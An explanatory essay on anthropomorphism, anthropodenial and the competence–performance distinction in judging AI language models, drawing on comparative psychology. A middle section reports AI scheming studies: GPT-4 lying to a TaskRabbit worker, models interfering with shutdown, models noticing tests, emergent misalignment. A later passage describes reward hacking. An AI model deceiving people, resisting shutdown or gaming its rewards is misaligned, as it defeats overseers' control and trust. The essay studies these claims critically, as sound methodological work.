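# Anthropocentric Bias and the Use of Comparative Psychology to Judge Understanding in AI

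## Inferring what a mind can do from how it behaves

A chimpanzee, a human infant and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can all take tests. A tester might hide food under one of two cups, make a toy appear to hang in the air without support, or type in a question, and then record what the subject does. Usually the tester wants to know whether the subject has some ability, such as counting, keeping track of a hidden object or working out what somebody else believes. The tester can't see an ability directly and has to infer it from passes and failures. That inference can be wrong because a subject may pass without having the ability or fail despite having it.

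Comparative psychologists have spent over a century trying to infer the mental abilities of nonhuman animals from their behavior. Their subjects cannot explain themselves, have senses and bodies unlike ours, and may not be interested in the task. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that AI researchers who borrow tests from human psychology face the same problem and should learn from comparative psychologists. Much of the difficulty comes from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits to a nonhuman without enough evidence, and anthropocentric bias, which is holding a nonhuman to human standards without justifying those standards.

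### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it can do, from its performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The distinction comes from linguistics. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake but still knows the past tense of "swim".

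Firestone describes competence as what a system knows, which is awkward for machines because people disagree about whether they know anything. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) want to avoid settling that dispute by their choice of words. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. "Ideal conditions" must mean the absence of irrelevant obstacles rather than unlimited help, since otherwise a pupil copying from an answer sheet would count as good at division.

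An arithmetic exam can produce every combination of competence and result. One pupil can do long division and gets the sums right. Another can do it equally well but panics and hands in a blank page. A third cannot divide and copies a neighbour's correct answers, while a fourth, who also cannot divide, works alone and gets everything wrong. The examiner sees only two good papers and two bad ones. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), states that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not disprove it.

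Infants are a less obvious example than the pupil who panics. Babies drop their favourite toys without any sign of expecting them to fall, either because they have no idea of gravity or because they have poor control of their hands. To test infants without relying on their hands, psychologists showed them some objects resting on a surface and others floating unsupported, and timed how long they looked. The infants looked longer at the floating objects. Firestone takes this to show that they had the knowledge all along but lacked a way to display it.

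### Understanding as a reliable ability

"Understanding" is harder to define than "competence", and researchers disagree about it. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the responding language-processing researchers thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. For judging tests, a modest working definition is enough: understanding something means having an ability with it that holds reliably across varied contexts. A child who understands addition can add numbers she has never added before, whether they are written as figures or shown as coins on a table, while a child who has memorised a list of sums can match her only on the sums in that list.

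Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and tests can provide evidence about it. Some philosophers will think this sense requires too little. John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of correct behaviour is enough for understanding, because a person could answer questions in Chinese by following a rule book for shuffling symbols and still understand no Chinese. The working sense covers the part of the question that experiments can address, but it does not refute Searle.

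Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, is a further question. A newborn feels pain while understanding almost nothing about it. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore treat consciousness as a separate topic, and they consider a model's reports about its own inner life weak evidence on it. A test of arithmetic or analogy provides no evidence about consciousness either way.

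Psychologists call the general ability behind a test a construct, and a test has construct validity if it accurately measures that ability. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 conference keynote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds the practical criterion that scores should predict the wider ability. A test can be valid for one kind of subject but not for another. Few people could pass a medical licensing exam by memorizing vast amounts of text, so a pass is some evidence of a human candidate's medical reasoning. A language model's training data may have included the questions or close variants of them, which researchers call contamination. In that case, a pass is much weaker evidence.

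### How a language model takes a test

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together, and the model handles each token as a single symbol. For example, "100" may be one token and "99" another. Tokens work well for ordinary prose but make arithmetic on long numbers harder, because they may not line up with the digits that belong in the same column. Voudouris and colleagues note that performance rises greatly when researchers reduce this problem.

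Given any text, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a low one. To write an answer, the system picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A tester can also ignore the written answer and use the probabilities directly. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence, so a tester can check whether the model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". This tests grammar without requiring the model to answer questions about it, much as the infants did not need to hold anything.

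The prompt is the text that the model receives. It may contain only a question, or it may first give a few solved examples, which often improve the answers without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). The prompt may also ask the model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so the model can do more computation before it answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and Millière and Rathkopf stress that the same model can fail a problem when allowed few tokens for these steps and solve it when allowed more. A score therefore reflects the prompt and the amount of computation allowed, as well as the model.

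### Two errors and two neglected probabilities

Over-attribution is crediting a system with an ability that the evidence does not support, and under-attribution is denying it an ability that it has or that the evidence leaves open. In *Animal Cognition and Human Values*, the philosopher Birch (2017) matches these to false positives and false negatives. He prefers them to "anthropomorphism" and its opposites because their meanings differ slightly. For example, someone who credits dogs with a magnetic sense on weak evidence has over-attributed without attributing a human trait.

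Both errors involve a mistake about likelihoods. The likelihood of a result, given a hypothesis, is how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a system either has a general ability to solve some type of puzzle or can only recall answers by rote, and that these are the only possibilities. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after a test:

$$\frac{P(\text{ability}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{rote}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{rote})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{ability})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{rote})}$$

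Suppose a system is equally likely to have an ability or to be answering by rote. Suppose also that a system with the ability passes the standard test 95% of the time, while a rote system passes 90% of the time because the puzzles are well known. If the system passes, the probability that it has the ability rises only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

Now the tester changes the items so that remembered answers no longer fit. An able system passes this version 85% of the time and a rote system 15%. A second pass would raise the probability of the ability from 51% to about 86%, and a failure would lower it to about 16%. But suppose the new version also contains an obstacle unrelated to the ability, such as a confusing answer format, which cuts the able system's pass rate to 30% and leaves the rote system's at 15%. A failure would then lower the probability only to about 47%,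 because even an able system would fail 70% of the time.

| Result | Likelihood if able | Likelihood if rote | Probability of the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the standard test | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Then a pass on the changed test | 85% | 15% | 86% |
| Or a failure on the changed test | 15% | 85% | 16% |
| Or a failure on the changed test with the obstacle | 70% | 85% | 47% |

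(The last three rows all start from the 51% in the top row, and they assume that, once it is settled which kind of system this is, the result of one test does not affect the chances on the other.)

The over-attributing tester correctly judges that an able system would pass the standard test 95% of the time, but neglects that a rote system would pass 90% of the time. If she supposes that a rote system would pass only one time in ten, she will conclude after the first pass that the system is able with a probability of about 90%. People made this kind of mistake about Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner's face. The under-attributing tester neglects how often an able system would fail. If he overlooks the obstacle, he will conclude from the failure that the probability that the system is able is 16%, when it is 47%.

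Testers in real experiments don't know these percentages, and much of their skill lies in designing tests that widen the gap between them. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not learn to talk, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English sounds, so the failure is weak evidence about their competence for language. Researchers therefore tried teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who grew up in a human household. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but did not acquire the grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, which fits the arithmetic, since a failure is stronger evidence once an obstacle has been removed. However, Nim was only one animal, and other obstacles may have remained.

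The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains that demanding more evidence before granting an ability produces more false negatives, while demanding less produces more false positives. Raising the bar is therefore no substitute for a better test. Where to set it depends partly on how much harm each error would do. Birch argues that when scientists advise on animal welfare law, credible but inconclusive evidence of pain should be enough, because wrongly denying pain to an octopus does far more harm than wrongly granting it. This difference in harm is a reason to protect the octopus even if the probability that it feels pain is low, but it doesn't change that probability.

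Some critics of AI testing want a stricter rule, under which a machine's behaviour is no evidence of a general ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as a connection between the machine's words and the things they refer to. In the formula, this amounts to fixing the ratio of likelihoods at one until such a reason is found. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, states the rule in probabilities and derives the absurd consequence that failure at a task would support the presence of the theoretical feature, even though the feature is supposed to help produce success. Rushing's argument counts against the blanket rule, but not against the narrower complaint that a particular test, such as the standard test above, has a ratio close to one.

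### Both errors in one experiment

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found both errors in the same models. They used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. They asked each model for the finished grid and for its rule in words, then judged by hand whether the rule captured the concept the puzzle's designers intended.

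When the models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people working from pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest values, sorted them by size and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. The digits were arbitrary labels, so their size should not have mattered.

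With pictures as input, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. One obstacle was reading the grid's dimensions from the image. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have overestimated these models on text and underestimated them on pictures.

A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, although the grid did follow from the rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The study covers only models from 2025. The human figure is also less certain than it looks, because about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. People saw only the pictures, so nobody knows how many of them would have exploited the digits too.

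## Why people credit machines and animals with too much

A 1961 photograph shows a chimpanzee named Ham grinning on the way to the capsule that would carry him into space. Many people who see the picture think he looks excited or proud, but chimpanzees make this face when they are afraid. The philosopher Dacey (2017), in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, uses the picture to show that people automatically interpret an animal's behaviour as they would a person's. This habit works well among people, because a human grin usually does mean happiness. It also persists when people know better, so Ham still looks happy to someone who has just learned that he was probably frightened.

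Dacey uses "anthropomorphism" to mean this habit of thought, not the mistakes it causes, because the habit sometimes leads to the right answer. The mistakes are not always overestimates of intelligence. People who mistake Ham's fear for happiness misjudge his feelings, but they don't overrate his intelligence, since happiness takes no more intelligence than fear.

### When people see minds

People anthropomorphize more in some situations than in others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains the variation by three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the case ("elicited agent knowledge"). The second is the wish to understand and predict what something will do ("effectance motivation"), and the third is the wish for company ("sociality motivation"). Because of the third factor, the theory predicts that lonely people will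 anthropomorphize more than people with plenty of friends.

Experimenters have found effects that the theory predicts. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, robots with humanlike voices or gestures encourage anthropomorphism by making people think of humans. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* cites an experiment on the wish to predict, in which participants anthropomorphized gadgets described as unpredictable significantly more than those described as predictable. A chatbot can involve all three factors at once because it writes like a person, its next answer is hard to predict, and some people use it for company.

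### Why a warning is not enough

Dacey doubts that scientists' training protects them from this bias, because experts show other unconscious biases even when they deliberate carefully, for example when scientists hire staff or doctors choose treatments. He looks to research on racial bias for ways to correct such errors. In one common task, participants briefly see a black or white face and then say whether a picture shows a tool or a weapon. When experimenters told some participants that race could bias their answers and that they should avoid using it, those participants made more racially biased errors than participants who received no such instruction.

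In another experiment, participants planned to think of a particular word whenever they saw a black face. Planning to think "safe" reduced the bias, but planning to think "accurate" did not. Dacey concludes that people need specific information that counters the stereotype, and that a general demand for accuracy does little. This is partly why he rejects the idea of curing anthropomorphism with Morgan's canon, the rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one suffices. He instead suggests checklists, which could include rival explanations and known mistakes, such as being impressed by an animal's success and forgetting the hundreds of practice trials behind it.

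This extrapolates from judgements about race to judgements about animals, and Dacey says his proposals still need testing. A rule could also improve what a researcher publishes without changing the researcher's first impression. But the researcher would still have to judge whether the simpler explanation is enough, and the same bias can affect that judgement.

### Fluent language and the ELIZA effect

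In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that kept a conversation going largely by turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, the program could ask why she was unhappy without representing anything about unhappiness. Some users still felt that it understood them. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute more understanding or feeling to a program than its workings justify.

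Language has this effect partly because people have long treated it as the best evidence of thought. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the idea to Descartes, who believed that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. He believed that neither animals nor machines could do this. Until recently he was right about machines, so anyone who got a sensible answer to an unexpected question could safely assume it came from a person.

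Animals give weaker cues than chatbots do. A chimpanzee's grin resembles a human grin, but the rest of its behaviour shows that it is not human. A chatbot's user sees only text, and all of it may look like something a person would write. Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They explain why language should be an especially strong trigger, but their article is a conceptual review and doesn't measure how much stronger it is.

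Fluency is good evidence of understanding in people because few of them could explain fractions clearly without understanding them. A language model has learned to predict human text, so it may write fluently about fractions even if it can't reliably work with them. Its fluency is even weaker evidence of beliefs and desires. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, grants that models are competent at many tasks but denies that a fluent style is evidence that they believe or want anything.

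The philosophers Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with modern language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might just strengthen the illusion. A long conversation gives a system without understanding more chances to make mistakes, so the absence of mistakes is some evidence of understanding. But this evidence is weak if the user asks only easy questions and isn't looking for mistakes.

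### What a five-minute video can change

How others describe language models also affects the mental capacities people attribute to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The fourth watched no video. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

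| Average rating out of 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each and left the bodily ratings almost unchanged. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. People who watched the companion video saw more of a mind in the models but trusted their answers less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

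Chen and colleagues found the same effect on attributions nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities. All the groups were rating the same technology, so the difference between them came from the videos and isn't evidence about the models. However, the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. One of the cognitive capacities was "doing computations", and a high rating for that is reasonable.

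### Human exams and humanlike answers

Researchers can make the same error when they give a model an IQ test or a university entrance exam and interpret the score as they would a person's. As with the medical licensing exam, the score may mean less because of contamination. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds another reason, "approximate retrieval", in which the model assembles an answer from similar questions and answers without having seen the exact question. Searching the training data for copies of the exam would not rule this out.

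A related mistake is to infer from humanlike answers that a humanlike process produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "ascription fallacy". Its main example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its makers see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. But they trained it to match human choices, so it should match them closely whether or not it uses a humanlike process.

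Da Pelo and colleagues also tested other language models on a task in which people learn from rewards over pairs of linked choices. These models had no special training on the task and received only information about its structure, yet they predicted human choices about as well as Centaur did. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. A good fit therefore doesn't require Centaur's special training, but it might still require humanlike processes, because the other models also learned from human text and might have acquired such processes from it. To argue that a good fit can arise without them, Da Pelo and colleagues rely on a separate comparison of how models and minds are built.

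### The apes who learned to sign

The best-known case of over-attribution by a whole research field is the study of language in apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells it as a warning to AI researchers. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to Washoe, a young chimpanzee they raised much like a child. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to express new meanings, as humans do. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, reported that Koko had learned over 1,000 signs, and in 1978 she announced that language no longer belonged only to humans.

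When Washoe signed "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan on a lake, she may simply have been naming two things she could see. To find out, the researchers would have needed to know how often she produced meaningless pairs of signs, but they mostly recorded the impressive ones.

Herbert Terrace, who led the Nim Chimpsky project, at first hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He then recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers, counted the signs, and saw in the videos that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, much like Clever Hans's questioners. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange" and continued in the same way. Terrace suggested that apes had learned to keep signing for things they liked until they got a treat, which would require no grammar. After he published his results, funders withdrew from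 the field.

### From ape language to AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar mistakes in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from an AI system. In a much-repeated anecdote, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

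Summerfield and colleagues also object that some experiments lack controls. In one set, researchers told models to finish a series of maths problems but also to let themselves be shut down partway through. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless comparison, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts, wavering between finishing the problems and shutting down may show only how models handle conflicting demands.

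Summerfield and colleagues also criticize mental language that goes beyond the results. One study reported that models "know" when someone is testing them, because they could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. But an image classifier can tell indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, since we learn little from the performance about what he would do offstage. But a chatbot's users deal with the character it plays, so if that character is stable, talking about its goals may be a good way to predict what it will do.

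None of this rules out scheming by AI systems. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming is possible and want better experiments because the risk is serious. AI researchers have an advantage over the Gardners because they can run the same scenario thousands of times with one detail changed. They also don't always need to establish a general claim. One good sentence from an ape wouldn't show that apes have grammar, but a single well-documented act of sabotage is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model never sabotages anything.

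### Evidence that needs no motive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, add measurements to this criticism. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually have another model judge how many answers are misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues changed the judge and the scoring cut-off, the measured misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge still classified 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Studies of harmful training data therefore need a comparison with harmless but unusual data.

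They propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting, and functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use. Neither requires a claim about what the model intends. A claim about why the model behaves that way requires causal evidence, which researchers get by changing the suspected cause and testing rival explanations.

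One objection is that demanding strong evidence can delay action, as it once delayed tobacco regulation. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody describes it as proof of a motive. An engineer who sees an agent disable its own shutdown script has reason to restrict the agent, whether or not it "wanted" to survive.

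The right lasting remedy still depends on the cause. Gupta and colleagues cite a follow-up investigation that traced much of the shutdown resistance in one reported case to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Clearer instructions might fix that problem, but they would be a poor safeguard against an agent that was really trying to preserve itself.

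## Why people credit nonhumans with too little

Scientists who want to avoid the mistakes people made about Washoe may make the opposite mistake. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist de Waal (1997) describes a chimpanzee named Georgia who filled her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming. She mingled with the other chimpanzees, kept her lips closed for minutes if necessary, and sprayed the visitors once they were close. When de Waal pointed at her and said he had seen her, she stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest. A strict behaviourist would say only that people's shrieks had rewarded Georgia for spraying, not that she had been planning a prank.

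De Waal objects that few researchers would describe a human prankster this way. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals" and returned to the idea in *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial* (1999). Researchers make this mistake when they reject a humanlike explanation before testing it, but not when they reject it because it failed a test.

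In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell 20 feet into the primate exhibit at a Chicago zoo. A gorilla named Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a door. Some scientists suspected she was acting on a confused maternal instinct, because people had raised her and used a stuffed animal to teach her parenting. De Waal replies that nobody would explain away a man's rescue of a dog by noting that he grew up around a kennel. He also argues that when two closely related species act alike, the simplest explanation is that similar mental processes produce the behavior.

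Smits complains in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence* that de Waal replaces one dogma with another by taking the continuity between human and animal minds for granted. The argument from relatedness also weakens with distance. In a passage quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, de Waal himself says that anthropodenial is the greater danger with species close to us and anthropomorphism with distant ones. A language model shares no ancestor with us. It may resemble us because it learned from human text, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

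### Three forms of anthropocentrism

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Buckner divided anthropocentrism into three forms, all of which could affect a study of bats. A researcher would show methodological anthropocentrism if she tested a bat's memory for places using coloured signs, a task that suits human senses. She would show evaluative anthropocentrism, which means valuing only humanlike behaviour, if she thought the bat's navigation unintelligent merely because people don't find their way by echoes. She would show semantic anthropocentrism if she defined a mental map as something an animal builds by sight, because then no bat could have one, however well it found its way.

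Buckner concentrates on the semantic form because a better experiment can correct a badly chosen task but not a badly chosen definition. Psychological terms are vague, much like "bald". People who have just been thinking of the actor Patrick Stewart set a stricter standard for baldness than people who have been thinking of the singer Cher. In the same way, people who have a human adult in mind set a strict standard for "memory" or "understanding". This is not always a mistake, since some abilities, probably including grammar with unlimited nesting of phrases, are unique to humans among animals.

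### Anthropofabulation

Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether animals have theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. The psychologists Penn and Povinelli doubt that they do. They say that a state inside one animal carries information about another's mental state, such as its anger, only if it varies with that mental state in a generally reliable way. But they don't say how reliably it must vary, and even humans often misjudge one another.

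Perfect reliability may not be worth having. If a low-ranking monkey loses 100 units of some benefit by ignoring a dominant monkey's anger, and 1 unit by running away unnecessarily, it should run whenever the chance of anger is above about 1%. At a 5% chance, running is still the better choice, even though 19 out of 20 escapes would be unnecessary. A tester who counted only the false alarms would therefore underestimate the monkey.

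Buckner adds plus signs to show how much reliability someone demands before granting the ability:

| Notation | Reliability demanded | Buckner's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ms | Some level, left vague | None |
| ms+ | Typical human performance | Semantic anthropocentrism |
| ms++ | The highest range of human performance | Anthropofabulation |

Anthropofabulation combines a human-centred definition with an exaggerated picture of what humans typically do. Povinelli, for example, requires an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations, yet he concedes that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings. Sceptics about animal memory require a conscious replay of past events, although human memory is largely reconstructed and people sometimes vividly "remember" things that never happened. Buckner thinks such definitions are tempting because people overrate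 their own rationality and invent careful reasons for things they did on a whim.

A strict definition has the advantage of separating humans cleanly from other animals, but it applies to few cases, even among humans, so it is little help in explaining how people or chimpanzees usually manage. Buckner has no objection to studying exceptional human abilities under a separate name, but he does object to treating them as the only "genuine" form of an ability when other researchers meant something more modest.

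People can hold language models to the same inflated standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a critic who expects near-perfect grammar from a model but dismisses human errors as slips. The critic needs a reason to excuse "I swimmed yesterday" when a person says it but not when a model produces it.

Test scores can also make people seem more capable than they are. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that the nonprofit ARC Prize uses to compare AI with humans. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the benchmark's human score of "100%" means that at least two people solved each task at least partly, not that anyone solved them all. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

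The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games and at first compared AI with the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level was scored by dividing the human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the second-best player needed 10 actions, another person who needed 15 would score only 44%. ARC Prize was free to set a demanding target, but a reader who took 100% for the ordinary human level would be comparing machines with people well above average.

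### Hume's dictum

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume observed that we judge animals' minds to be like ours because their behavior is like ours. He wrote that if someone proposes an explanation for a mental operation that humans and animals share, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". He complained that philosophers' theories of the mind were often too subtle to fit animals, children or even ordinary adults.

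Whether animals share an ability is often the point in dispute, so Buckner applies the rule wherever a reasonable definition might cover both humans and animals. He reads part of it as an "equal skepticism" clause, which requires testers to be as demanding about evidence for a human's ability as for an animal's. They should avoid criteria that only humans could meet, such as a spoken explanation, unless speech is part of the ability, and try to give both kinds of subject comparable experience and support. They should also treat what people say about their own thinking as behaviour that may mislead, not as a direct report of how those people did the task.

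Hume's mention of children and ordinary people also limits how demanding a criterion can be, because a criterion that most people fail can't be what the ordinary word means. The comparison depends on the age chosen. Six-month-old infants represent other minds so poorly that matching them would prove little, while no animal could match a twenty-year-old. Buckner suggests choosing children too young to have had experience that researchers could not reproduce for the animals. This helps with chimpanzees, who usually have less relevant experience than children. It is less useful for a language model, which has processed far more text than any child but has never handled a physical object.

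Hume's dictum makes tests fairer but doesn't guarantee that any subject will pass them. Buckner combines it with Morgan's canon because the two guard against errors at different stages. Hume's dictum applies when researchers decide what would count as having an ability, and Morgan's canon when they decide whether an animal's behaviour shows that ability.

### Four charges against deep networks

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) applies this reasoning to deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple connected units. Critics say these networks need too much data, are fooled by absurd tricks, can't explain themselves and cheat. Buckner answers each charge by examining the humans in the comparison more closely.

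Large numbers support the complaint about how much data AI systems need. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, contains 14 million labelled pictures. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from over 160,000 human games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 games in his life.

Buckner answers that critics undercount human examples. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, and each new view of an object can help the brain learn. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes therefore takes in 6,000 to 7,200 images, though common sense might count the session as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and recordings from sleeping rats show brain activity that corresponds to maze routes the rats had never taken. If the infant's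 brain replayed each image just four times, the total would be 30,000 to 36,000, which fits Buckner's estimate of tens of thousands.

This shows that "one example" undercounts what an infant sees, but not that infants and networks learn equally efficiently. Successive views of one toy are nearly identical, so 7,000 of them carry much less information than 7,000 pictures of different things. A fair comparison would also count the network's repetitions, since developers usually train it on the same pictures many times. And Lee would have had to replay every game in his head about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

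Adversarial examples are inputs designed to fool a neural network. In a famous case, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other adversarial examples look like meaningless patterns to people, but networks confidently label them as familiar objects.

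Buckner cites an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people the meaningless patterns and made them choose from a fixed list of labels, as the networks had to. People could then guess the networks' labels with high accuracy. A person can see that an inkblot looks like a duck without believing that it is one, but nobody had trained the networks to make that distinction.

Slightly altered pictures need a different answer, because people see no gibbon in the altered panda that a network labels a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial examples and found that they could still classify ordinary new pictures well. When the researchers instead removed the features that made networks vulnerable, performance on ordinary pictures fell. The networks had apparently found patterns that help to identify objects but that people don't notice. This is good evidence that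 they had learned something real about the categories. They can still be dangerous, since a sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car mistake it for a speed limit sign.

The third charge is that nobody can see why a network made a decision. Buckner points out that people are often wrong about their own reasons too. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants choose one option and the experimenter secretly hands them another. Most then give reasons for choosing the option they were handed, often without noticing the switch. Buckner concludes that people often give a plausible justification for a decision rather than a true account of what caused it. He accepts that we may have good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. A hospital, for instance, may want to know why a program recommended an operation, even if surgeons can't always explain their own decisions accurately.

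Cheating, or "reward hacking", means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. OpenAI trained a network to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Buckner compares it with players of the video game *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned them a few points. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, since its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

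The comparison shows that a player can exploit a score and still understand the task. But we have other evidence that the players understand, because they can explain what the game is about and play it properly when they want to. The boat's behaviour provides no such evidence. A tester could learn more than the circling reveals by removing the bonuses and measuring how quickly the network learned to finish the race.

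### Data hunger in language models

Buckner does not claim to have shown that deep networks are intelligent. He sets aside whether they can combine known ideas into new ones on the spot, transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, or tell causes from correlations. He also leaves out language, so his calculation about the toy is not a defence of language models.

For them the gap is enormous. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares roughly 10 million to 100 million words for young children with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many current models, a difference of at least ten thousand times. Children also seem to get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In his model, a child's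 odds of saying a given word grow as a power of the child's age:

$$\text{odds}\propto \text{age}^{\kappa}$$

If κ (kappa) were 1, each hour of listening would count as much as the one before. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3 across the groups of children. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A child with a 0.1% chance of saying a word at 15 months would have about a 61% chance at 30 months, compared with 0.2% if κ were 1.

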